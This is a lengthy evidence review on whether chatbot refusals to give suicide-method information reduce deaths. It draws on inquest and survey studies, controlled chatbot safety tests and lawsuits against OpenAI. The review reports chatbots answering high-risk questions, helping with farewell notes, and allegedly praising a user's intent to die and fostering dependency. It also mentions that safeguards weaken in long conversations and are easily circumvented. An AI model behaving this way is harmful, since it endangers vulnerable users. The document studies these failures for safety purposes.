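The earliest English figures are low. Researchers read inquest reports on 593 suicides in 2005 and found evidence that the internet had contributed directly to nine of them, or 1.5%. Seven of the nine people had researched the method they used. The same researchers found internet involvement in 2.4% of 166 suicides from 2006 and 2007 (interval 0.7% to 6.1%). They had chosen these 166 because of the methods involved, so the 2.4% is not an estimate for suicides in general. Few people owned a smartphone at the time, and later figures are higher.

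*Online harms?* (Rodway, Tham and colleagues, 2023) uses inquest evidence or other official reports on 544 of the 595 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK between 2014 and 2016. Sixty-eight of the 544 had searched online for information about methods. Twenty-one of them died by a method they had searched for, and 12 died by a different one. For the other 35, the records don't specify which method they had searched for. The share of searchers who died by a method they had searched for therefore depends on how the 35 are counted.

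| Which deaths count | Number | Share of all 544 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known matches only | 21 | 3.9% |
| Known matches, plus the same match rate (21 of 33) among the 35 | About 43 | 8.0% |
| Known matches, plus all of the 35 | 56 | 10.3% |
| Everyone who had searched | 68 | 12.5% |

The last row includes the 12 people who died by a method other than the one they had looked up. Counting them makes sense only if the search could have affected them in some other way, for example by putting them off the method they first considered.

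A match does not show that the search caused the death. Some people choose a method before they look it up, and some already know what they find. In ten of the 21 matches, the method was the one that more than half of the young people in the study used, so many of those ten might have died the same way without searching. The other 11 are more suggestive because a match on a less common method is less likely to be a coincidence. Rodway and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the information influenced the choice of method.

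The figures also miss many searches. Only 41 of the young people had a record of someone examining a device and finding nothing of concern. Another 14 had devices that nobody had searched, nine had recently deleted their history, and 352 had records with no mention of relevant online activity. Rodway and colleagues counted all of these people as having no suicide-related online experience.

If the 375 people without a usable record had searched for method information as often as the 169 whose online activity investigators documented, about 40% of the 544 would have done so. That is probably much too high, since coroners tend to record only what seems relevant to a death. But the true share could well be twice the recorded 12.5%. The range of 3.9% to 12.5% therefore covers only the cases investigators found. It could overstate the influence of searches and still understate how many people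 searched.

Adults seem to search less. *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) used clinicians' questionnaires about UK patients who died between 2011 and 2021. Among the 9,875 patients whose clinicians gave a definite answer, 7.7% had used the internet in connection with suicide, and 5.3% had looked for information about methods. Suicide-related internet use was less common among older patients, at 4% of those aged 65 and over compared with about 17% of those under 25.

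Clinicians answered "not known" for 43% of patients, and some of their definite answers are probably wrong. In *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (2025), Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues reported on 523 patients who had gone online because of their suicidal thoughts. Clinicians had not asked 89% of them about it, and only about a quarter had raised it themselves.

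The strongest sign that online information affects the choice of method is that uncommon methods account for a larger share of internet-related suicides. In the study of patients who died, one uncommon method accounted for 10.3% of deaths among those who had used the internet in connection with suicide, compared with 1.3% among patients of the same sex and similar age who were not known to have done so. In the 2005 inquests, unusual methods were used in five of the nine internet-related deaths, compared with only 1.7% of all suicides.

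People know of common methods without searching, so it makes sense that information would matter most for uncommon ones, as it seems to have in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The choice of method could also lead to the search, because someone already drawn to an unusual method has more reason to look it up.

### What survivors had looked for

In *Suicide and Self-Harm Related Internet Use*, Padmanathan, Biddle and colleagues (2018) analysed the answers that 1,198 adults and 315 children and teenagers gave hospital staff in Bristol after harming themselves. Among the adults, 8.4% had used the internet in connection with that episode, as had 26% of the younger patients. Of the 74 adults who gave details, 57 had researched methods and six had looked for help, including two who did both.

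Patients who had gone online were more determined to die. Among adults, 23% of those with the highest scores for suicidal intent had used the internet in connection with the episode, compared with 7% of those with the lowest. Because searchers were at higher risk to begin with, simply comparing them with people who don't search will make information look more dangerous than it is. Adults who had gone online were about as likely as the others to return after another episode within six months, but the interval around that result runs from about half to twice the odds.

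Suicide-related internet use was reported for similar shares of people who died and people who survived attempts: 7.7% of the patients who died and 8.4% of the adults who survived, and 24% of the young people who died and 26% of the young survivors. This is slight evidence against the idea that looking up methods makes attempts much deadlier, because searchers would then be more common among those who died. But the survivors were asked directly, while the figures for deaths depend on what police or clinicians happened to know, so the true shares among people who died are probably higher.

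Search logs don't depend on what people remember or choose to disclose. *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders Who Are Hospitalized* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021) examined the Google searches that 43 people aged 15 to 30 had made in the three months before a hospital stay for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Twenty-seven had made suicide-related searches, and nine (21%) had searched for the exact method they planned or used.

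That 21% is more than five times the 3.9% rate of known matches in the inquest study, which supports the suspicion that coroners' records miss many matches. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the nine had planned an attempt without making one.

Of the 24 people whose search timing the paper gives, 14 had made all their suicide-related searches at least four weeks before going into hospital, and only four had made all of them in the final week. Many refusals would therefore come weeks before the crisis they might affect, while other people still have time to notice and help.

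### Browsing and deliberate research

People search in very different ways, which affects what a refusal could do. Biddle, Derges and colleagues (2018), in *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, interviewed 13 people in their early twenties from the general population and 20 patients who had come to hospital after serious self-harm. All of them had used the internet in connection with suicidal feelings or self-harm.

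Most of the 13 young people browsed without a clear purpose. They typed in a general phrase or a description of how they felt, opened whatever came up and followed links from there. About half came across material on methods, but they usually didn't read it closely. Around three quarters had also looked for help, though some who looked for support ended up among people who encouraged one another to self-harm.

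Three quarters of the hospital patients had moved on to deliberate research. They often began it after an earlier attempt, and their questions became more specific as their intent grew. Many distrusted what other users had written, so they preferred factual sources, including reference material written for other purposes, and checked these against one another. While researching, they tended to avoid offers of help because they had made up their minds and did not want anyone to dissuade them.

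One young person in the community group and one hospital patient reacted differently to web pages that appear to describe suicide methods but instead contain a plea not to die. The young person found the page kind, put the phone down and went to sleep, while the patient was only annoyed and kept looking. Users might well react in these two ways to a chatbot that declines to give methods and offers support.

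The patients are the more worrying group. *Priorities for suicide prevention* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2016), a policy report on the same research, found that half of the patients interviewed had planned and carried out an attempt based on what they found online. A refusal seems least likely to stop this group, because they already tended to compare several sources and would have lost little more than time if one more had been closed to them. But a chatbot that answered freely would have saved them the work of comparing sources.

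Twenty patients from two hospitals are too few to establish how common each pattern is, and a larger survey suggests that the two overlap. Bojanić and colleagues surveyed 523 patients, of whom about 61% had gone online for information about methods and 57% for information about support. Only 11% gave methods as their sole reason. The survey covered a whole year, so the same person may have looked for support in one month and methods in another. It also recruited partly through charities, which probably reached people who were more open to help.

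Mental health staff interviewed for *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* (Bojanić, Kenworthy and colleagues, 2024) saw researching methods as a stage between suicidal thoughts and the intention to act. They worried that it could shorten the time between the two. They also thought that learning about a patient's research could give them more time to respond, because it alerted them to rising risk before the patient had a definite plan. These are the impressions of 12 clinicians, but they suggest that a question about methods can be useful to whoever receives it, if someone follows it up.

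### Information that puts people off

Some people look up a method and decide against it. In the Bristol interviews, patients ruled out methods that seemed risky or unpleasant from what they read, and a few of the young people were also put off by graphic material they had come across by accident. If this happens often, refusing to give method information could remove a deterrent.

*Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour* surveyed 1,398 people who had been suicidal, asking them to explain in their own words which methods they had considered and why. Their reasons for rejecting a method included fear of surviving, possibly with injuries (58 people), the effect on others (57), fear of not getting it right (51), and pain or violence (35). Only nine said they had dropped a method after researching it, but the survey did not ask about this directly, so nine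 is a minimum.

A direct answer might strengthen someone's fear of injury, but it might also remove the fear of getting it wrong, which had deterred 51 people from a method. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. But a chatbot can give the deterrent information without the method details, as with the warnings described earlier.

Someone who rejects one method may also go on to use another. In the inquest study, 12 young people died by a method other than the one they had searched for, and the information they found may have put some of them off their first choice. Inquest records don't include people whom a search put off suicide altogether, since those people are still alive.

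The same survey suggests that information has a limited effect in either direction. When people described thinking about suicide, 26% mentioned how effective a method seemed and 23% how accessible it was. When the 712 who had made an attempt explained the method they used, 12% mentioned effectiveness and 44% accessibility. Access seems to have mattered more at the time of the attempt than what people had learned about methods, which is a reason to expect restricting physical means to help more than restricting information.

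### How easily a refused user finds the same information

The displacement objection depends on the information being easy to find elsewhere, as it was in 2007. In May 2007, for *Suicide and the internet* (2008), Biddle, Donovan and colleagues searched four popular search engines as a person looking for methods might. They entered 12 simple search terms into each engine and examined the first ten results of every search. The 480 results led to 240 different sites, and just under half of these gave some information about methods, according to the University of Bristol's *Does the internet really influence suicidal behaviour?* (2008). Sites devoted to prevention or support made up 13% of the results, and a fifth of those also contained some method information.

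When researchers repeated the searches in 2014, the share of results leading to formal sources of help had halved, to 6.5%, while the share from general factual sites that described methods had grown from 9% to 21.7%. More than half of the results contained information about newer methods. The researchers had not searched for help, so their figures don't show what someone looking for support would have found.

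Search engines have changed since then, and the evidence on what they return now is less complete. Ofcom's *Search engines can act as one-click gateways to self-harm and suicide content* (2024) reports on tests of five search engines with common self-injury terms. One in five results glorified, celebrated or gave instructions for harmful behaviour. That category is broader than suicide methods, so comparing this figure with the earlier ones would not show a trend. *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death*, a study of American data from 2010 to 2021, notes that some sites with explicit instructions remained open to anyone, without effective age checks.

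Search engines also show crisis messages, so someone refused by a chatbot may see them when searching for the same information. About 85% of the patients in the 2025 survey had seen suicide prevention messages online, and 45% of those who saw them had followed a link, called a number or responded in some other way. On average, they rated the messages as neither helpful nor harmful. The survey provides no evidence that the messages stop people from finding what they were looking for.

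People who turn from a chatbot to Google may now get their answer from another AI system, since Google often places a generated summary above its results. In July 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of Google's AI search tools that used accounts set up for children and more than 2,600 searches. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the tools mishandled questions from children in a mental health crisis. Horváth (2026) reports in *A Google gond nélkül megírja a gyerek leckéjét* that the summaries gave a suitable helpline or professional guidance in only 58% of the cases that called for it.

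Google replied that the test used a narrow set of "ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). The 58% figure measures offers of help, not disclosure of methods, so we can't use it to estimate how often a refused user would get the details from a summary. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2007 searches that covers these tools.

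Some people come across the information without looking for it. About 4% of UK internet users had seen content promoting suicide in the previous month, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material*. Campaigners who tested a video app first learned of some methods from its AI-generated search suggestions (Molly Rose Foundation's *Suicide and self harm content still recommended at industrial scale*). A chatbot's refusal does not prevent either kind of exposure.

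None of these studies timed people's searches, so any estimate of the delay a refusal causes is a judgement. A refusal would probably delay a determined person by a few minutes if they wanted only a general idea of a method. Someone who wants details they trust, as the Bristol patients did, might need between an hour and several evenings to compare sources that disagree or don't fit their situation. Less determined people may never look again after a refusal, but we don't know how many do this.

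By the earlier estimates, severe intent would pass for far more people in an hour than in five minutes, so the length of the delay matters a lot. Those estimates assume that searching doesn't change people's state of mind, which is doubtful. The young people in the Bristol interviews browsed more, and read darker material, as their mood fell. An hour on a forum where strangers approve of suicide could strengthen a person's intent, so for someone who goes there after a refusal, the delay may do more harm than good.

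## What chatbots answer in controlled tests

A user has to look elsewhere only if the chatbot declines to answer. Researchers measure how often chatbots decline by sending them prepared questions or by having another AI model play a distressed user in conversation with them.

### How the tests work

The most informative figures come from a single set of 30 questions compiled by a team that included Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute. Some questions ask for statistics or facts about policy, some ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and some concern methods. Thirteen clinicians independently scored each question from 1 to 5 for the harm a direct answer might do, and these scores were used to group the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk.

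The researchers asked each model every question 100 times, because a chatbot may decline a question once and answer it the next time. Each attempt started a new conversation, so earlier replies couldn't affect later ones. The researchers then sorted the replies into direct answers and indirect ones, which included refusals, general safety messages and replies that only pointed to a crisis line.

A direct answer may be harmless or even helpful. A chatbot answers directly when it states how many people die by suicide each year, or when it gives good advice to somebody with suicidal thoughts. Counting direct answers also doesn't distinguish a vague sentence about a method from a page of instructions, or a bare refusal from a supportive reply that also leaves out the details.

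Single-question tests also differ from most real conversations. A person who has spent an hour describing a break-up gives the chatbot many reasons for concern, but a test question has no earlier messages. The model's answer has to suit everyone who might send that question, including nurses and novelists. It might withhold the same answer from someone whose earlier messages suggested they were in danger. These tests also miss the way safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

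### The models of 2024

McBain and colleagues published the first results in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They had tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October 2024 and collected 9,000 replies, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. None of the three directly answered any very-high-risk question, while ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk one.

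The models did much worse at the risk levels in between. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions and 73% of the low-risk ones. It tended to avoid some low-risk questions, including requests for sources of support. Gemini was less likely to answer at any level of risk. HealthDay (2025) reports that, across the three models, the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between very-low-risk questions and low-, medium- or high-risk ones. With only a few questions at each level, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but a filter that worked well would have produced a large one.

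### Consumer apps and developer access

Cantor and colleagues, including McBain, put the same 30 questions to newer versions of those three models and to xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama. They collected 30,000 replies in March 2026, half from the consumer websites and half through developer access.

Developer access is the programming interface that other businesses use to build these models into products such as homework tools, companion apps and games. The developer writes the system prompt and decides whether to add filters. Cantor and colleagues used no system prompt and added no filters, so they tested something close to the bare model.

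The table shows the share of replies that were direct. The figures in the first two rows are the study's own, and the others come from adding up its results for individual questions.

| Risk level | Number of questions | Consumer sites | Developer access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Medium | 10 | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| Low | 5 | 98.0% | Over 99% |
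| Very low | 4 | 99.1% | 100% |

The consumer sites distinguish between levels of risk far better than the 2024 models did. The sharp change between the top two rows is more worrying, because the consumer sites answered almost half of the high-risk questions, which mostly ask for general facts about how dangerous something is. Many people misjudge that danger and may survive because of it, so these answers could matter even though they contain no instructions.

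The average also covers large differences between chatbots. On the consumer sites, the share of high-risk questions answered directly ranged from 18% to 85%, depending on the model. A model's overall rate of direct answers is a poor measure of its safety. The model with the highest rate, 78% across all 30 questions, gave no direct answers to very-high-risk questions on its consumer site.

### How firm are these figures?

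Six questions are very few, even when each is repeated 100 times. One question accounted for 125 of the 138 direct answers from the consumer sites at the highest level of risk. Without it, the rate would be 0.5% on the consumer sites and 13.9% through developer access. With two or three more questions like it, the consumer sites' rate could be several times higher than 4.6%. The repetitions show only how consistently a chatbot responds to one particular wording, and people ask in many other ways.

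An older AI model classified the replies as direct or not, which added some further error. Its labels matched those of human raters on 289 of 300 replies, and on 57 of 60 at the highest level of risk. The 5% error rate at that level is about as large as the measured 4.6% rate of direct answers. But random errors would be spread over all six questions, and most of the direct answers came from one, so most were probably classified correctly.

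The average gap between the two routes comes from three of the five models. Their rate of direct answers to very-high-risk questions fell from 36% through developer access to 1% on the consumer sites. For the other two models, the rate was 8% through developer access and 10% on the consumer sites. Some companies seem to rely heavily on safeguards added to their apps, and others mostly on training.

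Those added safeguards also block direct answers to some requests for help. Four of the low- and medium-risk questions are requests for advice or support, for the user or a friend. Chatbots answered these directly nearly every time through developer access, compared with 86% of the time on the consumer sites. Most of the gap came from one chatbot that declined some of these requests every time. Indirect replies may still have included a crisis line.

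Of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions, 73.9% on the consumer sites and 64.4% through developer access also referred the user to crisis services or a mental health professional. These referrals may help, but the user already has the information.

### Have newer models become less strict?

The 2024 tests also used developer access, so the two studies allow a rough comparison over 17 months. For the three companies in both, the share of very-high-risk questions answered directly rose from zero to 21%.

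This looks like a serious decline, and part of it may be real, but the comparison has weaknesses. The 2024 version of ChatGPT was a small, cheap model, and the later study used a new automated method to sort the replies. Companies have also been trying to make their models refuse less often when a question could be innocent. A model that has learned to answer researchers and nurses will do worse on a test made of isolated questions, even if it has become better at recognising a person in danger. Only tests with a simulated person can show whether it has become better at this.

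### Apps built on these models

The results for developer access matter most for people who never use the AI company's own app. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a character in a video game. The character's replies may come from a well-known model, but the game's developer may never have thought about suicide or added safeguards for it.

Most such products probably do better than the bare model because their developers add some instructions. Cantor and colleagues expect them to fall between the two columns of the table. That is a reasonable guess, but a system prompt that only tells a model to play a character does not make it safer and could make it less safe.

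The little direct evidence on these products concerns referrals. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. According to the review, performance depends mainly on whether the designers built a product for clinical use, and much less on the underlying technology.

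### Conversations with simulated users

In August 2026 the research group Transluce released the largest test so far to use conversations instead of single questions. The group had AI models play 157 suicidal, psychotic or manic users and talk to 77 model versions from eight developers. The 50,000 conversations averaged about 20 messages. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

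Newer models did well on direct safeguards. Transluce found almost no cases in which these models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than models such as GPT-4o did. Many of the simulated users were difficult cases by design, so the results don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. But a model that almost never fails on hard cases probably rarely fails on easier ones of the same kind.

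This is very different from a 21% rate of direct answers, but both results can be right. Facilitating suicide is a narrower category than answering a factual question. Transluce's users also gave the models some sign of who was asking, which most of the 30 test questions do not. Together the studies suggest that newer models decide how to respond based more on the person and less on the topic.

If so, the models now direct their refusals at people who are visibly in danger, whom a refusal could help. But people who have moved on to deliberate research, like many of the Bristol patients, may tell a chatbot very little about how they feel. The safeguards could therefore work best for people who are still ambivalent enough to talk about their feelings. Refusals also seem most likely to help these people, so the gap in protection may lead to fewer deaths than it first appears to.

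Transluce found that the remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models sometimes helped with a farewell note even though the conversation had given them reason to worry. Axios reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply what they asked for. Withholding a farewell note would not make an attempt less deadly, since the note contains no information about methods, but the failure shows that a chatbot can overlook danger when a request looks routine.

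With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce compared the companies' apps with developer access and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from the banners that show crisis services. On this point it disagrees with Cantor and colleagues, who found a gap between the two. The disagreement is partly because two of the three models responsible for that gap come from companies Transluce's comparison didn't include. The tests also measured different things, since an app's filter may block a blunt question about methods but do nothing about a farewell note.

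Transluce depended on the companies for that access, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce has published its transcripts and a template of the legal agreements, so outsiders can check much of the work. The bigger uncertainty is whether an AI model can imitate someone in a suicidal crisis. A simulated user is in no danger, and it may describe distress more clearly than a frightened person would.

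Some newer tests vary the user's behaviour as well as the chatbot's. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios in which a simulated teenager can accept a refusal or push back against it, over up to 20 exchanges. The simulator writes each message in response to the chatbot's last one, so the conversation can develop differently with each model. This design could show how long a chatbot keeps refusing, which single questions can't.

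### Distress recognised, but no referral

DistressBench, a test that Scale AI published in October 2026, measures what a chatbot does after it detects that someone is in danger. It covered 25 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of test conversations, the model detected the user's distress but did not refer them to a crisis line or similar service. The title is misleading, because the 35% is a share of conversations, not of chatbots.

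Longer conversations made a referral less likely. Voss reports that Patrick Oathout, Scale AI's safety lead, said models tend to respond with kindness when they should be telling the user it is time to get help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes the same pattern, in which chatbots recognize a crisis well but then make no referral.

DistressBench didn't measure whether the models gave out method information, so its 35% can't be added to the rates of direct answers. It is still relevant to how much a refusal helps, because a chatbot that withholds the details and never mentions outside help delays the person without directing them to support. The missing referrals may matter less than they seem to, though. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, an American support service, has pointed out that nobody is sure who follows up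 on a referral or whether the handover to a human works.

Alerting someone else is another safeguard, and it can fail even when the chatbot's reply is sound. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and promised it would alert parents to dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no alert arrived. New accounts may be harder to assess if the system waits for a pattern to build up, but a parent would presumably expect an explicit statement to trigger an alert.

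### The pattern across studies

The review by Kelly and colleagues, which covers research up to the end of 2025, had similar findings. Chatbots were good at empathy and validation, and few gave overtly harmful replies under ordinary conditions. They did worst when the risk was moderate or ambiguous, often failing to recognise it or to suggest human help. Referrals often came only after several exchanges. The leading companies' chatbots did better than openly available models and many companion apps.

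Later research by the company Mpathic found the same weakness. Six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026)). Researchers may have contributed to this by mostly testing obvious cases. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies.

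All the chatbots in the 29 papers reviewed had been trained to withhold information, but none suggested, without being asked, that a suicidal person or their family put dangerous items out of reach. The evidence that restricting access in this way saves lives is much stronger than the evidence for withholding information, and a chatbot could recommend it in one sentence.

Kelly and colleagues also found that people who deliberately try to get round a chatbot's safeguards can easily obtain harmful replies.

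### What share of dangerous requests do refusals stop?

The tests allow a rough estimate of how often a dangerous request ends without a direct answer from the chatbot. The main uncertainty is what people actually ask. If all dangerous requests resembled the very-high-risk questions, the consumer sites would stop 95% of them. If they all resembled the high-risk questions, the sites would stop 52%. An equal mix gives 74%:

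(95.4% + 51.6%) ÷ 2 = 73.5%, or 74% before rounding the two shares

The same calculation for developer access gives 48%.

Single-question tests don't capture what happens when real users continue after a refusal. No published test gives a usable figure for how many of them get an answer later in the conversation. If a quarter of those first refused did, the share stopped would fall from 74% to 55% on the consumer sites, and from 48% to 36% through developer access. However, the newer models seem to withhold more from someone who is plainly in danger, which would raise the share stopped.

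| How the person reaches the model | Very-high-risk questions stopped | High-risk questions stopped | Plausible share of dangerous requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own consumer site or app | 95% | 52% | 50–90% |
| Another developer's app | Not measured | Not measured | 30–80% |
| Developer access with nothing added | 75% | 20% | 20–70% |

The last column is a judgement, and its ranges are wide because the answer depends heavily on the kind of question. For the companies' own apps, about 70% seems a reasonable single figure. All five models count equally in the tests, although far more people use some than others. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and ChatGPT's results on the two highest levels of risk were close to the average for the five.

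The first row matters most, since few people in a suicidal crisis are likely to set up developer access. The second is harder to judge because it includes everything from carefully supervised health services to companion apps with hardly any safeguards. The table leaves out models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. These lack the protections of a company's app, and the published tests give no reliable rate for them.

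## Deaths after chatbot conversations, company figures and reporting laws

Tests with simulated users show how a chatbot replies, but they can't show whether its replies affect deaths. The little public information about deaths after real conversations comes mostly from lawsuits in which families blame a chatbot.

### What the families allege

The lawsuits describe four ways a chatbot may have contributed to a death: giving method information, encouraging the person, leading them to rely on it emotionally, or failing to refer them to help or alert anyone. Refusing to give method information directly addresses only the first. The table shows the main allegations in three of the best-documented cases, none of which has gone to trial.

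| Case | Method information | Encouragement | Emotional reliance | Failure to refer or alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Raine, 16 | Gave detailed instructions | Validated and encouraged his plans | Fostered dependency by design | Detected the danger but kept the conversation going |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Not a main allegation | Responded to his intention to die with praise and a farewell | Fostered dependency by design | Often fails to respond properly to acute distress (a general claim about ChatGPT) |
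| Mathias Habib, 15 | Not a main allegation | Presented death as freedom | Exploited his vulnerabilities to create dependency | Did not end the conversation or alert emergency services |

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them, says that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions in his final hours. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were, but that the company put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). They claim OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

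On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use. After the Raines sued, the company added parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress.

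The Raine case gives some idea of what can follow a safe reply. If both sides describe the conversations accurately, ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help and also gave him detailed instructions. He would then have got the information without looking elsewhere, which would be a failure of the safeguard rather than source substitution. However, the 100 referrals don't show how often ChatGPT declined to give Adam details, or what he would have done if it had declined every time, because a chatbot can refer a user to help and still answer the question. In the controlled tests, most direct answers to the more dangerous questions also included a referral.

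In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey alleges that he turned to ChatGPT for help and that it made him dependent and gave him method information.

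Zane Shamblin's parents put more weight on encouragement. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after an upgrade to GPT-4o. On the morning of his death, he indicated that he was about to act, and ChatGPT allegedly replied by praising him and saying goodbye. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reproduces part of that reply.

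The plaintiffs' lawyers make the claim about emotional reliance in a joint memorandum covering these seven cases and the Raines'. They blame this reliance on ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability, and say these features could replace human relationships.

One of several suits filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese teenager who died that April. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the chatbot made Mathias believe someone with his character was bound to suffer. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) adds the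 allegations that Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself and that, weeks later, it helped him schedule social media posts for after his death. The allegation about the posts resembles a failure Transluce found in simulated conversations, where models treated a suicidal user's request as a practical task.

If the published accounts are complete, withholding method details would probably have made no difference to Mathias. A chatbot might have made a difference by noticing the danger, challenging what he had come to believe and involving another person.

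### Where the cases stand

No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge brought 12 California suits together and paused them until a coordinating judge took over (*Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, and Adam Raine's parents opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the lawyers' memorandum concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The other three involve people who survived, so the number of suits doesn't equal the number of deaths.

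The group had about two dozen suits in July, according to Swift (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* also reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News. A main legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

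In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt another suit, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then died by suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the federal case concerns his death and a state case concerns hers. The Straits Times (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide.

The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Their examples include chatbots that promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it. The states don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so their suits may produce more evidence about how often its safeguards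 fail and less about what happened to any one user.

### What a lawsuit can and can't show

If the Raines prove their allegations, their case will establish that a person can get method information from a mainstream chatbot and die soon afterwards. But even many proven cases would not show how often this happens.

Lawsuits are a very unrepresentative sample because they tend to leave out both the refusals that prevented a death and those that only sent the user to another source. To sue, a family has to find the conversations, see a connection with the death and persuade a lawyer that the case is strong enough. Cases with alarming transcripts are the most likely to get that far. If a chatbot refuses and the user lives, there is no death to sue over. If it refuses and the user dies after finding the same details through a search engine, the family has a much weaker claim against the chatbot's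 maker.

The fact that someone died soon after using a chatbot also does little to show that the chatbot contributed, because so many people use one. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The true number could be well above or below this, since users differ from the world's population in age and country. Either way, many people will have used ChatGPT in their last week for reasons unconnected with their death.

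The transcripts are better evidence than timing because they show what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what the person would have done after a refusal. OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts doesn't settle this either, because someone can be at high risk for years and still survive a particular night because they lack a piece of information.

A trial could produce much more detailed evidence about displacement than coroners' records usually hold. California's standard jury instructions allow a judge to tell jurors that conduct was not a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have occurred without it. OpenAI could therefore argue that the person would have died anyway, and the lawyers could examine whether the person had already looked up the same information elsewhere. But the jury would probably be comparing ChatGPT as it was with a chatbot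 that withheld method details and also didn't flatter, encourage or build dependency, so a verdict for the family would not show that withholding the details alone would have saved the person.

### OpenAI's weekly estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) reports that ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI now reports a billion or more weekly users, and the same share of them would be at least 1.5 million, although the share may have changed.

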